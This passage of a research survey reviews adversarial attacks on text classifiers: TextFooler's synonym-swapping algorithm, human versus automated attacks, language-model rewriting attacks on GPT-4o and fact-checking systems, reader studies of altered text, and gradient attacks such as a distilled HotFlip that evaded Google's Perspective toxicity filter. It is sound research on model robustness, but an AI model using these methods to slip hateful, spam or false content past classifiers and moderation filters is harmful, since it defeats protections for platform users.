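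Ribeiro and colleagues contrast their rules with a character flip in the style of HotFlip. Changing "What has been the result of this publicity?" to either "What's been…" or "What haL been…" led a model to the same wrong answer. They call the "haL" version nonsensical, which goes too far. Unlike the contraction, it is not natural, but most people would still read "haL" as "has".

The researchers also compared their program with crowdworkers, who had ten attempts to reword a sentence so that the model's answer changed but the meaning didn't. The crowdworkers succeeded for 34% of image questions and 25% of film reviews, and the program did about as well, with 36% and 26%. When crowdworkers instead chose from the program's five best paraphrases, the rates rose to 45% and 33%.

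Experts found it hard to write general rules. Twenty-six people with training in machine learning or NLP wrote rules that made 3.0% of the correct answers wrong for image questions and 3.3% for film reviews. The program's rules made 14.2% and 10.9% wrong, after the same experts had removed those that changed the meaning. The experts accepted only about 9 of the 20 rules they saw for image questions, so people still had to check the program's rules.

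### How TextFooler chooses synonyms

TextFooler, the synonym attack by Jin and colleagues, needs no gradients. It ranks words by how deleting each one changes the target model's scores:

```
importance = fall in the score for the correct label
             + rise in the score for the new label, if the answer changes
```

Suppose a classifier scores a review 0.90 for positive and 0.10 for negative. Deleting "film" lowers the positive score to 0.88, so the importance of "film" is 0.02. Deleting "great" lowers the positive score to 0.40 and raises the negative score to 0.60. Because this changes the predicted label, the importance of "great" is the drop in the positive score plus the rise in the negative score, or 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00.

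TextFooler skips stopwords and works through the remaining words, starting with the most important:

1. It lists up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that of the original word. The vectors come from a set that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
2. It removes candidates with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses a sentence-encoding model to compare the meaning before and after. It discards candidates below a similarity threshold.
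4. It queries the target model with the rest. If any of them changes the answer, it picks the one that best keeps the meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that most lowers the score for the correct label and moves to the next word.

On short film reviews, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing an average of 16.7% of the words. When it changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. On longer reviews, TextFooler lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing just 6.1% of the words, but it used 1,134 queries per review.

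TextFooler's sentence check weakens the attack but improves the text. Without the check, the attack cut BERT's accuracy on the short reviews to 6.2%, but it also changed "their computer animated faces are very expressive" to "their computer animated faces are very diction". With the check, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective".

Some bad swaps still pass TextFooler's checks. It changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is a synonym for a different sense of "show". Whether a swap is valid also depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" rarely changes the sentiment of a film review, but it can change whether one sentence follows from another, because "a kid is running" doesn't imply "a girl is running".

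### When people attack a classifier by hand

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked whether people could do better than such programs. They gave 43 crowdworkers film reviews that a RoBERTa classifier labeled as positive or negative. The crowdworkers could only replace single words and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After every change, they saw the classifier's confidence, and colors marked the words that influenced it most.

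The researchers ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews. Besides TextFooler, they used:

- **Genetic**, which makes many altered versions of a text and develops the most promising ones further.
- **BAE**, which hides a word and lets a language model suggest replacements that fit the context.
- **SememePSO**, which picks words that share basic units of meaning and searches over combinations of them.

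Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of each text from 1 to 5. The third column of the table is the product of the first two and estimates how often an attack both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. The last two columns cover only the examples that did both.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Of these, kept the sentiment | Did both (estimate) | Fall in naturalness | Average queries |
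|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 | 515 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

People kept the sentiment less often than any of the programs. The differences in naturalness between their successful examples and the programs' were not statistically significant, but these comparisons involved few examples and could have missed a moderate difference.

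Fooling the classifier by replacing words was hard mainly because the replacements had to preserve meaning and grammar. Without those constraints, crowdworkers fooled it 86% of the time. NLP researchers did even worse than the crowdworkers on the constrained task.

An attack can change a review's meaning while preserving its sentiment. One review called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and a crowdworker changed it to "simplest" and "boggles" to "amazes". Readers still rated both versions as very negative, presumably because the rest of the review made the sentiment clear. BAE used "liest", which isn't a word. BAE favors words that fit the context, and these can have the wrong meaning. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), it replaced "powerful" with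 "short", while a newer attack used "emphatic".

People's clearest advantage was needing only 10.9 queries on average. But this figure leaves out the queries the software used to choose which words to highlight, at least one for each word in the review. Reviews in this collection average 215 words, according to Jin and colleagues, so adding one query per word would bring the total to about 226 per review, still fewer than any of the programs but not far below BAE's 293. The attack also took a lot of human time, with crowdworkers spending an average of 111 minutes on four reviews.

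### What people did differently

In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) looked for the reasons by analysing the word changes in the examples that had kept their sentiment, including examples that failed to fool the classifier.

People chose more common words than the programs did. On average, a crowdworker's replacement was about half as common in the classifier's training data as the original word, while TextFooler's was about one-twelfth as common. People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of every program except Genetic.

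Words that express sentiment made up 22.9% of the words crowdworkers replaced, slightly more than the 16.5% to 21.8% for the programs. Crowdworkers also tended to replace words near the beginning and end of a review, as did TextFooler and SememePSO.

Despite the highlighting, the crowdworkers showed almost no tendency to replace the most influential words first, although attacks that replaced more influential words succeeded somewhat more often. Their early changes affected the classifier's confidence most, and changes after about the sixth round had little effect.

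These findings describe what people did but don't prove that it made them efficient. They also come from a single set of 170 film reviews, and the researchers had no information on the crowdworkers' language skills.

### Paraphrases written by language models

Language models can now rewrite whole sentences fluently, so automatic attacks no longer have to change one word at a time. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used several copies of a model to attack text classifiers built on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. One copy explains why the classifier gave its answer, another writes instructions for changing the text, a third rewrites it, and a fourth checks that the meaning is similar. The process repeats for up to eight rounds.

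The attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the dataset. An earlier attack, which used fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase, never succeeded on more than 1.2%. A filter that looks for improbable text, as a sign of poor fluency, missed more than 95% of the new rewrites that fooled GPT-4o.

Many of these rewrites may not be valid, however. Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that hateful and toxic comments had often become less aggressive, and that placeholders had replaced links and phone numbers in spam. A classifier is right to let through a comment that is no longer hateful. This could also explain why every successful rewrite of hate speech fooled a second classifier that had played no part in the attack. Only a language model checked whether the rewrites kept their original meaning, and it sometimes gave high scores to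 rewrites with invented details.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on systems that search for evidence and then judge whether a political claim is true. GPT-4o rewrote each claim up to ten times, and the only feedback it received was the system's verdict of true or false. The rewrites fooled three modern systems on 20% to 40% of claims and cost about $0.30 to $0.50 per claim. TextFooler and three other attacks that change words or characters succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims.

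That comparison greatly favors the rewrites. The other attacks need a model's scores, which these systems don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a substitute model and also limited them to ten queries. They argue that rewriting itself accounts for most of the gap, because GPT-4o still succeeded on 15% to 36% of claims with fixed instructions. But that version also queried the real systems, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of rewriting from that of direct access.

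The successful rewrites were longer and harder to read than the originals, and often added words such as "reportedly" and "might". Such words can change whether a claim is true. For example, "the senator reportedly took a bribe" can be true even if the senator never took one. Automatic checks compared the meaning of the rewrites with that of the originals, but nobody asked people to judge the final rewrites.

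Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared people with a language model, Llama 3.3, in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. Both tried to fool a classifier that judges whether a personal story is true or made up. They had up to ten attempts to reword each story so that the classifier changed its answer, and they saw the classifier's confidence after every attempt.

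| Goal | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a made-up story seem true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story seem made up | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People adjusted their wording to the goal. For example, to make a story seem made up, they used more words about thinking, which psychologists associate with invented accounts. Llama 3.3 made similar changes whichever goal it was given, and these nearly always made a story seem more truthful. It took 3.0 attempts on average to reach its best version, compared with 4.5 for people, so the advantage people had over programs in 2021 didn't extend to this model.

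Llama 3.3's rewrites also stayed closer to the original stories. Separate raters judged whether each rewrite fitted a short summary of the original. People's rewrites scored lower than the originals, while the model's did not. The researchers therefore excluded the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 human rewrites before calculating the success rates.

Pfründer and colleagues then asked Llama 3.3 to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception. The classifier labelled 35.4% of the made-up stories as true after a single paraphrase, compared with 53.8% after the model's first deliberate attempt to deceive the classifier. Someone who uses a language model only to tidy up a text could therefore cause the same error unintentionally.

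## How readers judge adversarial text

An attack program can check whether a classifier's output has changed, but not whether a person would still read the text the same way or believe a human wrote it. Most attacks use a second model or a grammar checker to estimate those judgments. When researchers asked readers instead, many of the published examples did badly.

### Four constraints on an altered text

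Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on an attack into four kinds. They illustrate each kind by changing the first line of a Shakespeare sonnet, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", in a way that violates the constraint.

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
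| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect tampering | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

The last version keeps the meaning, but the first recorded use of "gonna" dates from 1806, long after Shakespeare's death.

Attackers usually preserve a text's meaning in order to preserve its correct label, though this doesn't always work. For example, if a classifier sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

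The constraints that matter depend on what the attacker wants. A student disguising a plagiarised paper needs correct grammar. People who download a pirated PDF may know that someone altered it to get past a filter, and won't mind as long as they can read it. Typos break grammar almost by definition, but a text with only a few may not look suspicious.

### Asking readers about TextFooler

Jin and colleagues asked readers to rate each text altered by TextFooler as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average rating was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs.

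Morris and colleagues objected to asking readers how similar two sentences are, because sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even if one changed word reverses the meaning. Instead, they asked crowdworkers whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the passing score. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the older Genetic attack averaged 2.70.

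Some of the changes were plainly invalid. TextFooler turned "beautifully articulated portrayals" into "terribly jointed portrayals", and "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that calls the first review negative after the change has hardly made a mistake.

LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of Genetic's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, the number of cases of "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294.

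Morris and colleagues mixed 100 short film reviews with their TextFooler versions and asked ten people per text whether a computer had altered it. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They said the altered reviews were computer-altered 57% of the time, and said the same of the originals 19% of the time.

### A stricter version of the attack

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search method but rejects more candidates. They asked people how similar a swap must be to preserve the meaning, and used the answers to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the original word and its replacement, and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They also added LanguageTool to block new grammatical errors.

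The table compares the two attacks on BERT. The researchers asked readers about meaning only for the three sets of reviews.

| Dataset | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
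| SNLI (sentence pairs) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Readers' accuracy at spotting the alterations also fell, from 69.2% to 58.8%. This test used only the short film reviews.

Removing the word threshold raised the attack's success rate on short film reviews the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

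BERT therefore resists careful synonym swaps much better than TextFooler's published results suggest. But the low success rates don't prove that BERT is robust, because the strict thresholds probably reject some acceptable swaps too. For example, TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept, but TFAdjusted found no way to alter that review.

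The stricter constraints also show that the choice between TextFooler's search and the genetic one makes little difference. These are the results for both searches under both sets of constraints, again on short film reviews.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic search | 95.0% | 3,226 |
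| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's greedy search | 10.6% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic search | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Changing the search method moved the success rate by at most four points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80. Under the strict constraints, readers also judged the output of the two searches similarly. The meaning scores were 4.06 for greedy search and 4.11 for genetic search, and readers spotted the alterations with 58.8% and 56.9% accuracy, respectively. Neither search uses gradients, but the comparison shows that two very different searches can produce text of similar quality under the same constraints.

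Training on adversarial examples did not make BERT significantly harder to attack, even when the examples were better. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, while TFAdjusted produced only 825 but better ones. Morris and colleagues added each set to the training data and retrained BERT five times. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, and TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Jin and colleagues had reported a gain in robustness, but Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs and suspect that the earlier gain came from a single lucky run.

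### Why automatic checks let bad swaps through

Later work supports the complaint about synonym attacks. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that four common ways of choosing replacement words often produce ungrammatical text or change the meaning, and that the usual filters catch far too few of these. Thesaurus-based attacks ignore which sense of a word the sentence needs, and attacks that compare word vectors can accept words that are related but not synonymous.

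In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated from people's ratings of single swaps that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed do not preserve meaning. The figures can be this high because each extra swap makes a text more likely to contain a bad one. If half of all swaps were sound, only about 3% of texts with five swaps would have no bad ones. But a text can change in meaning and keep its label, so the estimate is better evidence about meaning than about validity.

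The filters fail partly because they are models too, and an attack can fool them as well as the classifier. With a similarity filter, an attack counts an altered text x′ as a success under two conditions:

```
f(x') ≠ f(x)   and   S(x, x') ≥ ε
```

f is the classifier, S is the similarity score from a second model and ε is the threshold. If S is wrongly high, the attack records an error by the classifier when the filter made the mistake.

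*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example with the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side". The attack changed the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly switched its answer to "contradiction", but the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that many attacks use as a filter, gave the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93. According to Morris, TextFooler's similarity threshold is only 0.5.

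Morris also attacked two similarity filters directly by replacing at least three words in a text with their opposites and checking whether the similarity score stayed high. He rated each filter from 0 (useless) to 1, according to how many ordinary adversarial examples it let through before it let through these reversals. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73, depending on the dataset and classifier. The newer BERTScore scored lower in all nine comparisons, though it had been better at telling synonym swaps from antonym swaps in a separate test.

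Fluency checks can fail just as badly. In *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences accepted strings that the researchers call word salad. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), which concerns texts planted in training data, found no strong correlation between human judgements and either of two similarity scores, one from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

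### A survey of nine attacks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran the largest test with readers in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They ran nine word-level attacks on classifiers for film and business reviews, and showed more than 3,000 original and altered texts, each up to 50 words long, to 378 adults.

Each participant first saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time. For each text, they chose the sentiment, judged the grammar, rated how clear the meaning was and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then tried to find the changed words in four more altered texts, and afterward compared those four with their originals.

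Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. They suspected a computer of altering 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. In the texts they suspected, they found 45.28% of the changed words. When the researchers told them how many words had changed, they found 52.38%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would assign 28.14% of the altered texts to a different class. But participants also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28.14%.

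The attacks varied widely. Clarity in the table runs from 1 (not clear) to 4 (very clear).

| Attack | Method | Labelled correctly | Suspected | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 |
| FGA (a faster Genetic) | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 |
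| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 |
| BERTAttack | Words from a language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 |
| BAE | Words from a language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 |
| CLARE | Words from a language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 |
| Originals | | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 |

Readers labelled texts from the top four attacks correctly at a rate not significantly different from that for the originals. They found texts from BAE and CLARE among the least suspicious, but labelled them little better than by guessing, presumably because words that fit the context often had the wrong meaning.

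The suspicion rates are probably higher than these attacks would normally cause. Readers became more suspicious as the share of changed words rose, and the researchers chose similar numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts where they could. About a third of the TextFooler texts in the first part of the survey had 35% to 40% of their words changed, whereas Jin and colleagues reported an average of 16.7% on short film reviews. FGA and IGA could change at most 20% of the words, which gives them an advantage in the table.

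### Unclear meaning and bad grammar

Participants suspected altered texts more often when they found the meaning unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

The result for grammar is less certain. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. They conclude that bad grammar does not explain why a text seems unnatural. But participants answered the question "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that the grammar was good. If the analysis counted "yes" as a report of errors, participants were in fact more suspicious of texts in which they saw errors.

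A mix-up of this kind would explain two other odd results. Participants apparently saw fewer errors in texts with more changed words, although LanguageTool found more errors in those texts. BERTAttack's texts also had the fewest errors of any attack when participants saw them without the originals, but the most added errors when participants compared them with the originals. The finding about unclear meaning comes from a separate question, so it isn't affected.

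### Gradient search and typos were missing

None of the nine attacks used gradients. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out HotFlip because it didn't work with the latest BERT-based models, a reason unrelated to how its text reads. They left out typos because they assumed, without testing, that people could easily detect them and spelling checkers could easily reverse them. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, people reading quickly had missed most single typos.

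The survey is strong evidence that many word-swapping attacks produce implausible text, at least in short English reviews. It doesn't test whether gradient-based search makes text implausible.

Xu and colleagues did test gradient search on readers, though on a much smaller scale. They attacked classifiers of Yelp reviews with TextFooler and five gradient-based methods. Three of these methods shift the words' vectors along the gradient and then substitute the nearest real words. Their output scored so badly on automatic measures that the researchers didn't show it to readers. The other two, TYC and a word-swapping version of HotFlip, replace one word at a time.

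Crowdworkers then judged 50 reviews from each of the remaining attacks at each strength tested. HotFlip's reviews read almost as naturally as the originals when it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 92.5%, but less naturally when it lowered accuracy to 75.3%. At about that strength, TextFooler's reviews read slightly more naturally than the originals, and it was the only attack whose reviews were good paraphrases. All three attacks sometimes reversed the sentiment.

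This comparison favors TextFooler, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. TextFooler was limited to similar words that kept the sentence's meaning, and Xu and colleagues describe no such rule for their version of HotFlip.

### Degrees of suspicion

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) included typos and replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale. Crowdworkers rated short film reviews from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

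| Text | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
| Genetic | 2.23 | 22% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Typos (Pruthi and colleagues' attack) | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

Readers found typos more suspicious than TextFooler's synonyms, but the typo attack could misspell up to half the words in a review, whereas Pruthi and colleagues had allowed one or two typos. A single typo can look innocent, as when the typo attack changed "graced" to "gaced" at the start of a review. TextFooler changed the same opening to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike".

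These readers were much less suspicious than those in the 2023 survey. Tonni and colleagues suggest that the results agree if every rating above 1 counts as suspicion. That rule gives 71% for altered texts, but it also gives 61% for originals, compared with 21% in the survey. With either way of counting, altered reviews raised suspicion only about 10 points more often than originals, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues found a gap of 39 points. The heavily altered texts in the survey may explain some of the difference.

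Individual readers also disagreed. Of 315 texts that three people rated, only 43 received the same score from all three. Automatic measures of similarity to the original text barely predicted the ratings, with correlations no stronger than −0.14.

Tonni and colleagues trained a model on the ratings and used it to steer TextFooler away from suspicious wording. They tested this on 23 texts that the model had rated especially suspicious, and in 18 cases most judges found the new version more human than the ordinary TextFooler version. An attacker can therefore search for wording that both causes errors and reads naturally, although the test was too small to show much about how often this would work.

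The same researchers looked for the kinds of change that readers mind most in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025). They showed people 1,800 customer reviews beside their TextFooler versions, with the changed words highlighted, and asked how different the two were on a scale from 1 to 5. Three kinds of change looked likely to cause trouble:

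- **Altered names:** In a review about importing cables from "the us and china", TextFooler changed "china" to "porcelain".
- **Wrong word forms:** It changed "a technical salesperson" to "a technician salesperson".
- **Foreign words:** It changed "bill" to "lois", French for "laws".

Only altered names had a significant effect on ratings. Texts with an altered name averaged 3.12, compared with 2.82 for all texts. Only 22 texts contained foreign words, too few to rule out an effect. The three kinds of change together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

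Tonni and colleagues then barred TextFooler from making these changes and reran it on the 449 texts with the worst ratings. Readers rated 247 of the new versions closer to the originals than the old versions. Some of this improvement is probably due to chance, because the researchers chose texts with bad ratings, and such ratings tend to improve when different people judge the same text again. They didn't collect new ratings of the old versions for comparison.

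### Readers and fluent rewrites

Most of these studies test attacks that swap words in short reviews. In *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later summary of the 2023 survey, Dyrmishi notes that the survey predates the recent surge in large language models, whose fluent text may arouse much less suspicion.

In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people compared made-up personal stories with short summaries of the events behind them. They judged the stories equally realistic whether or not the wording had been changed to fool people or a classifier. This supports the validity of the rewrites, but participants weren't asked to look for tampering.

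Warning readers that a text has been altered may not help them much. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with academic writing experience looked for altered passages in research papers. They had difficulty finding synonym swaps even after the researchers told them the papers contained an attack. Stray punctuation was easier to see when they had a clean copy beside it.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested ordinary edits by current language models that were not meant to fool a classifier. Readers recognised only 43.0% of the altered posts as AI-altered, and correctly identified 67.3% of the human-written ones. Asking the model not to sound like AI made little difference, with readers recognising 44.6% of those posts. Readers recognised 48.9% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 37.2% of those altered by the much smaller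 Gemma 3 4B.

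## Whether gradient-based examples are plausible attacks

Critics of gradient-based examples doubt that anyone outside a laboratory would use them, though they seldom dispute that the examples fool models. A spammer can't see inside a mail provider's filter, wants customers to read the message, and may get it delivered by guessing at spellings. Whether the doubt is justified depends on what the attacker wants and on what kind of example the gradient search produces. A reader can understand a word with one letter changed by HotFlip much more easily than a string of unrelated tokens.

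### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attacks by what the attacker may submit.

| Type | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
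| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam that delivers an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate has to stream that particular boxing match. The spammer has more freedom, because any message that advertises the product will do.

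Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who study an attack for security reasons to name at least one real system that someone would plausibly attack that way. They couldn't find one themselves for indistinguishable changes. An attacker may benefit from subtlety, but one who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed roughly the same kind of attacker, one who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues pointed to earlier work on spam as a better model. That work began with spammers' actual practice of misspelling words that filters associate with spam.

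Their criticism concerns the limits that researchers place on edits, mostly to images, and doesn't address how the attacker finds an edit. Any of the five attackers can use a gradient search. HotFlip's flips and the typos of Sun and colleagues are content-preserving. So is a trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a film review, although it looks suspicious. Only an attacker with no constraints could use prompts made entirely of gibberish.

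The case against gradient-based attacks on text therefore needs more than the missing example. It rests on four premises:

1. Attackers lack the gradients.
2. The text must pass a human reader.
3. Simple filters remove such text.
4. Attackers have cheaper means.

Any one of these four objections, if true of a given system, could make the attack unlikely. Anyone who thinks the attack is plausible has to answer all four for the same system.

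### Premise 1: attackers lack the gradients

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, object that most text attacks need the target model's gradients or confidence scores. Someone who posts hate speech learns only whether the site accepted the message. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about software that detects network intrusions, since its owners don't design it for outsiders to inspect or query.

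Attackers can get the parameters of open-weight models, because the developers publish them. If a company builds a screening tool on an unmodified Llama or Qwen model, an attacker can download the same model and compute its gradients exactly. The attacker may still not know the instructions the company gives the model with each text. If the company has trained the model further, the attacker has only a similar model.

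Access to a related model can be enough because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that they also fool models other than the one used to find them. How well they transfer varies widely. The typos that Gan and colleagues chose to fool Mistral-7B also did some harm to GPT-4's performance, but Jia and Liang's gibberish lost most of its effect on other models.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, went a step further and trained a network to imitate a gradient-based attack. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the results of a slower process. They did it in four steps:

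1. They trained their own toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments from a public collection of 160,000.
2. They ran HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in the training data and recorded every flip.
3. They trained a second network to predict the next flip from the text alone, including which character to change and what to change it to.
4. They used that network to alter 136 other toxic comments until their own classifier no longer considered them toxic, and then submitted the results to Google's Perspective API.

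Only the second step uses gradients, and these come from the researchers' own classifier. The finished network produces attacks without gradients or access to Perspective, and it was 19 to 39 times as fast as HotFlip's beam search.

Perspective labels a comment toxic if it gives a probability above 0.7, non-toxic below 0.3, and uncertain in between. The altered comments had five flips on average, and 42% of them lost the "toxic" label. In one comment, changing "sucks" to "xuxks" lowered the probability from 0.93 to 0.22. The changes barely affected readers in a separate test, where annotators called 87.6% of altered toxic comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

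The 42% includes comments that Perspective moved only to "uncertain", and the average probability fell only from 0.90 to 0.67. The researchers also trained their classifier on comments that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had published, an advantage that many attackers lack. They didn't submit randomly altered comments to Perspective for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the gradients. On their own classifier, though, random flips took an average of 56 changes to succeed, compared with about five for the distilled network.

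Two papers from 2025 extend the same idea. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* applies transferable, gradient-guided attacks to a detector in commercial use, though for computer files rather than text. *Q-FAKER* describes a text attack that sends no queries to its target, and tests it on classifiers for spam, toxicity, disinformation and sensitive information.

A defender of the premise can reply that an example that transfers to one classifier can still fail against a whole system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The early layers block attacks that depend on many attempts, every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and few events reach the layer where deep learning is most useful. The verdict also takes time, so the attacker may not learn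 which attempt failed or why.

This reply limits how much gradients could help an attacker, but it doesn't show that attackers can't get them. Gilmer and colleagues quote older security advice that designers should assume they can keep little secret, but that they will be too pessimistic if they imagine an attacker who knows everything.

### Premise 2: the text must pass a human reader

Some attacks do depend on a reader's trust. A phishing page, which imitates a real website to steal passwords, has to fool the visitor as well as the detector. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues asked whether pages that evade detectors also deceive people. Yuan's doctoral thesis reports that users are more likely to notice the ones with typos.

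In other attacks, the audience is on the attacker's side. People who watch a pirated boxing match put up with odd cropping or footage filmed off a television. Someone who sends an insult wants the target to understand it and doesn't care whether the text looks tampered with.

Chen and colleagues build their case on senders of this kind. A person who wants to get an offensive message past a filter has two aims, to get it through and to convey its meaning, and nothing in either requires the change to be invisible. They therefore rank an attacker's goals in two groups:

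- **First priority:** fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning, and using little computation and few queries.
- **Second priority:** making small changes, and writing fluent, grammatical text.

To see what follows from this ranking, they wrote an attack called ROCKET, which uses simple rules such as adding spaces, changing characters and appending unrelated words. They compared it with published attacks, including TextFooler and BERTAttack, and asked annotators whether the altered texts kept their harmful meaning. The highest possible score was 2.

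| Attack | Disinformation | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| TextFooler | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| BERTAttack | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Crude edits look worse but keep the message. Swapping words to hide the changes can destroy the message, as when a synonym attack called PWWS changed "toaster" in an offensive post to "wassailer".

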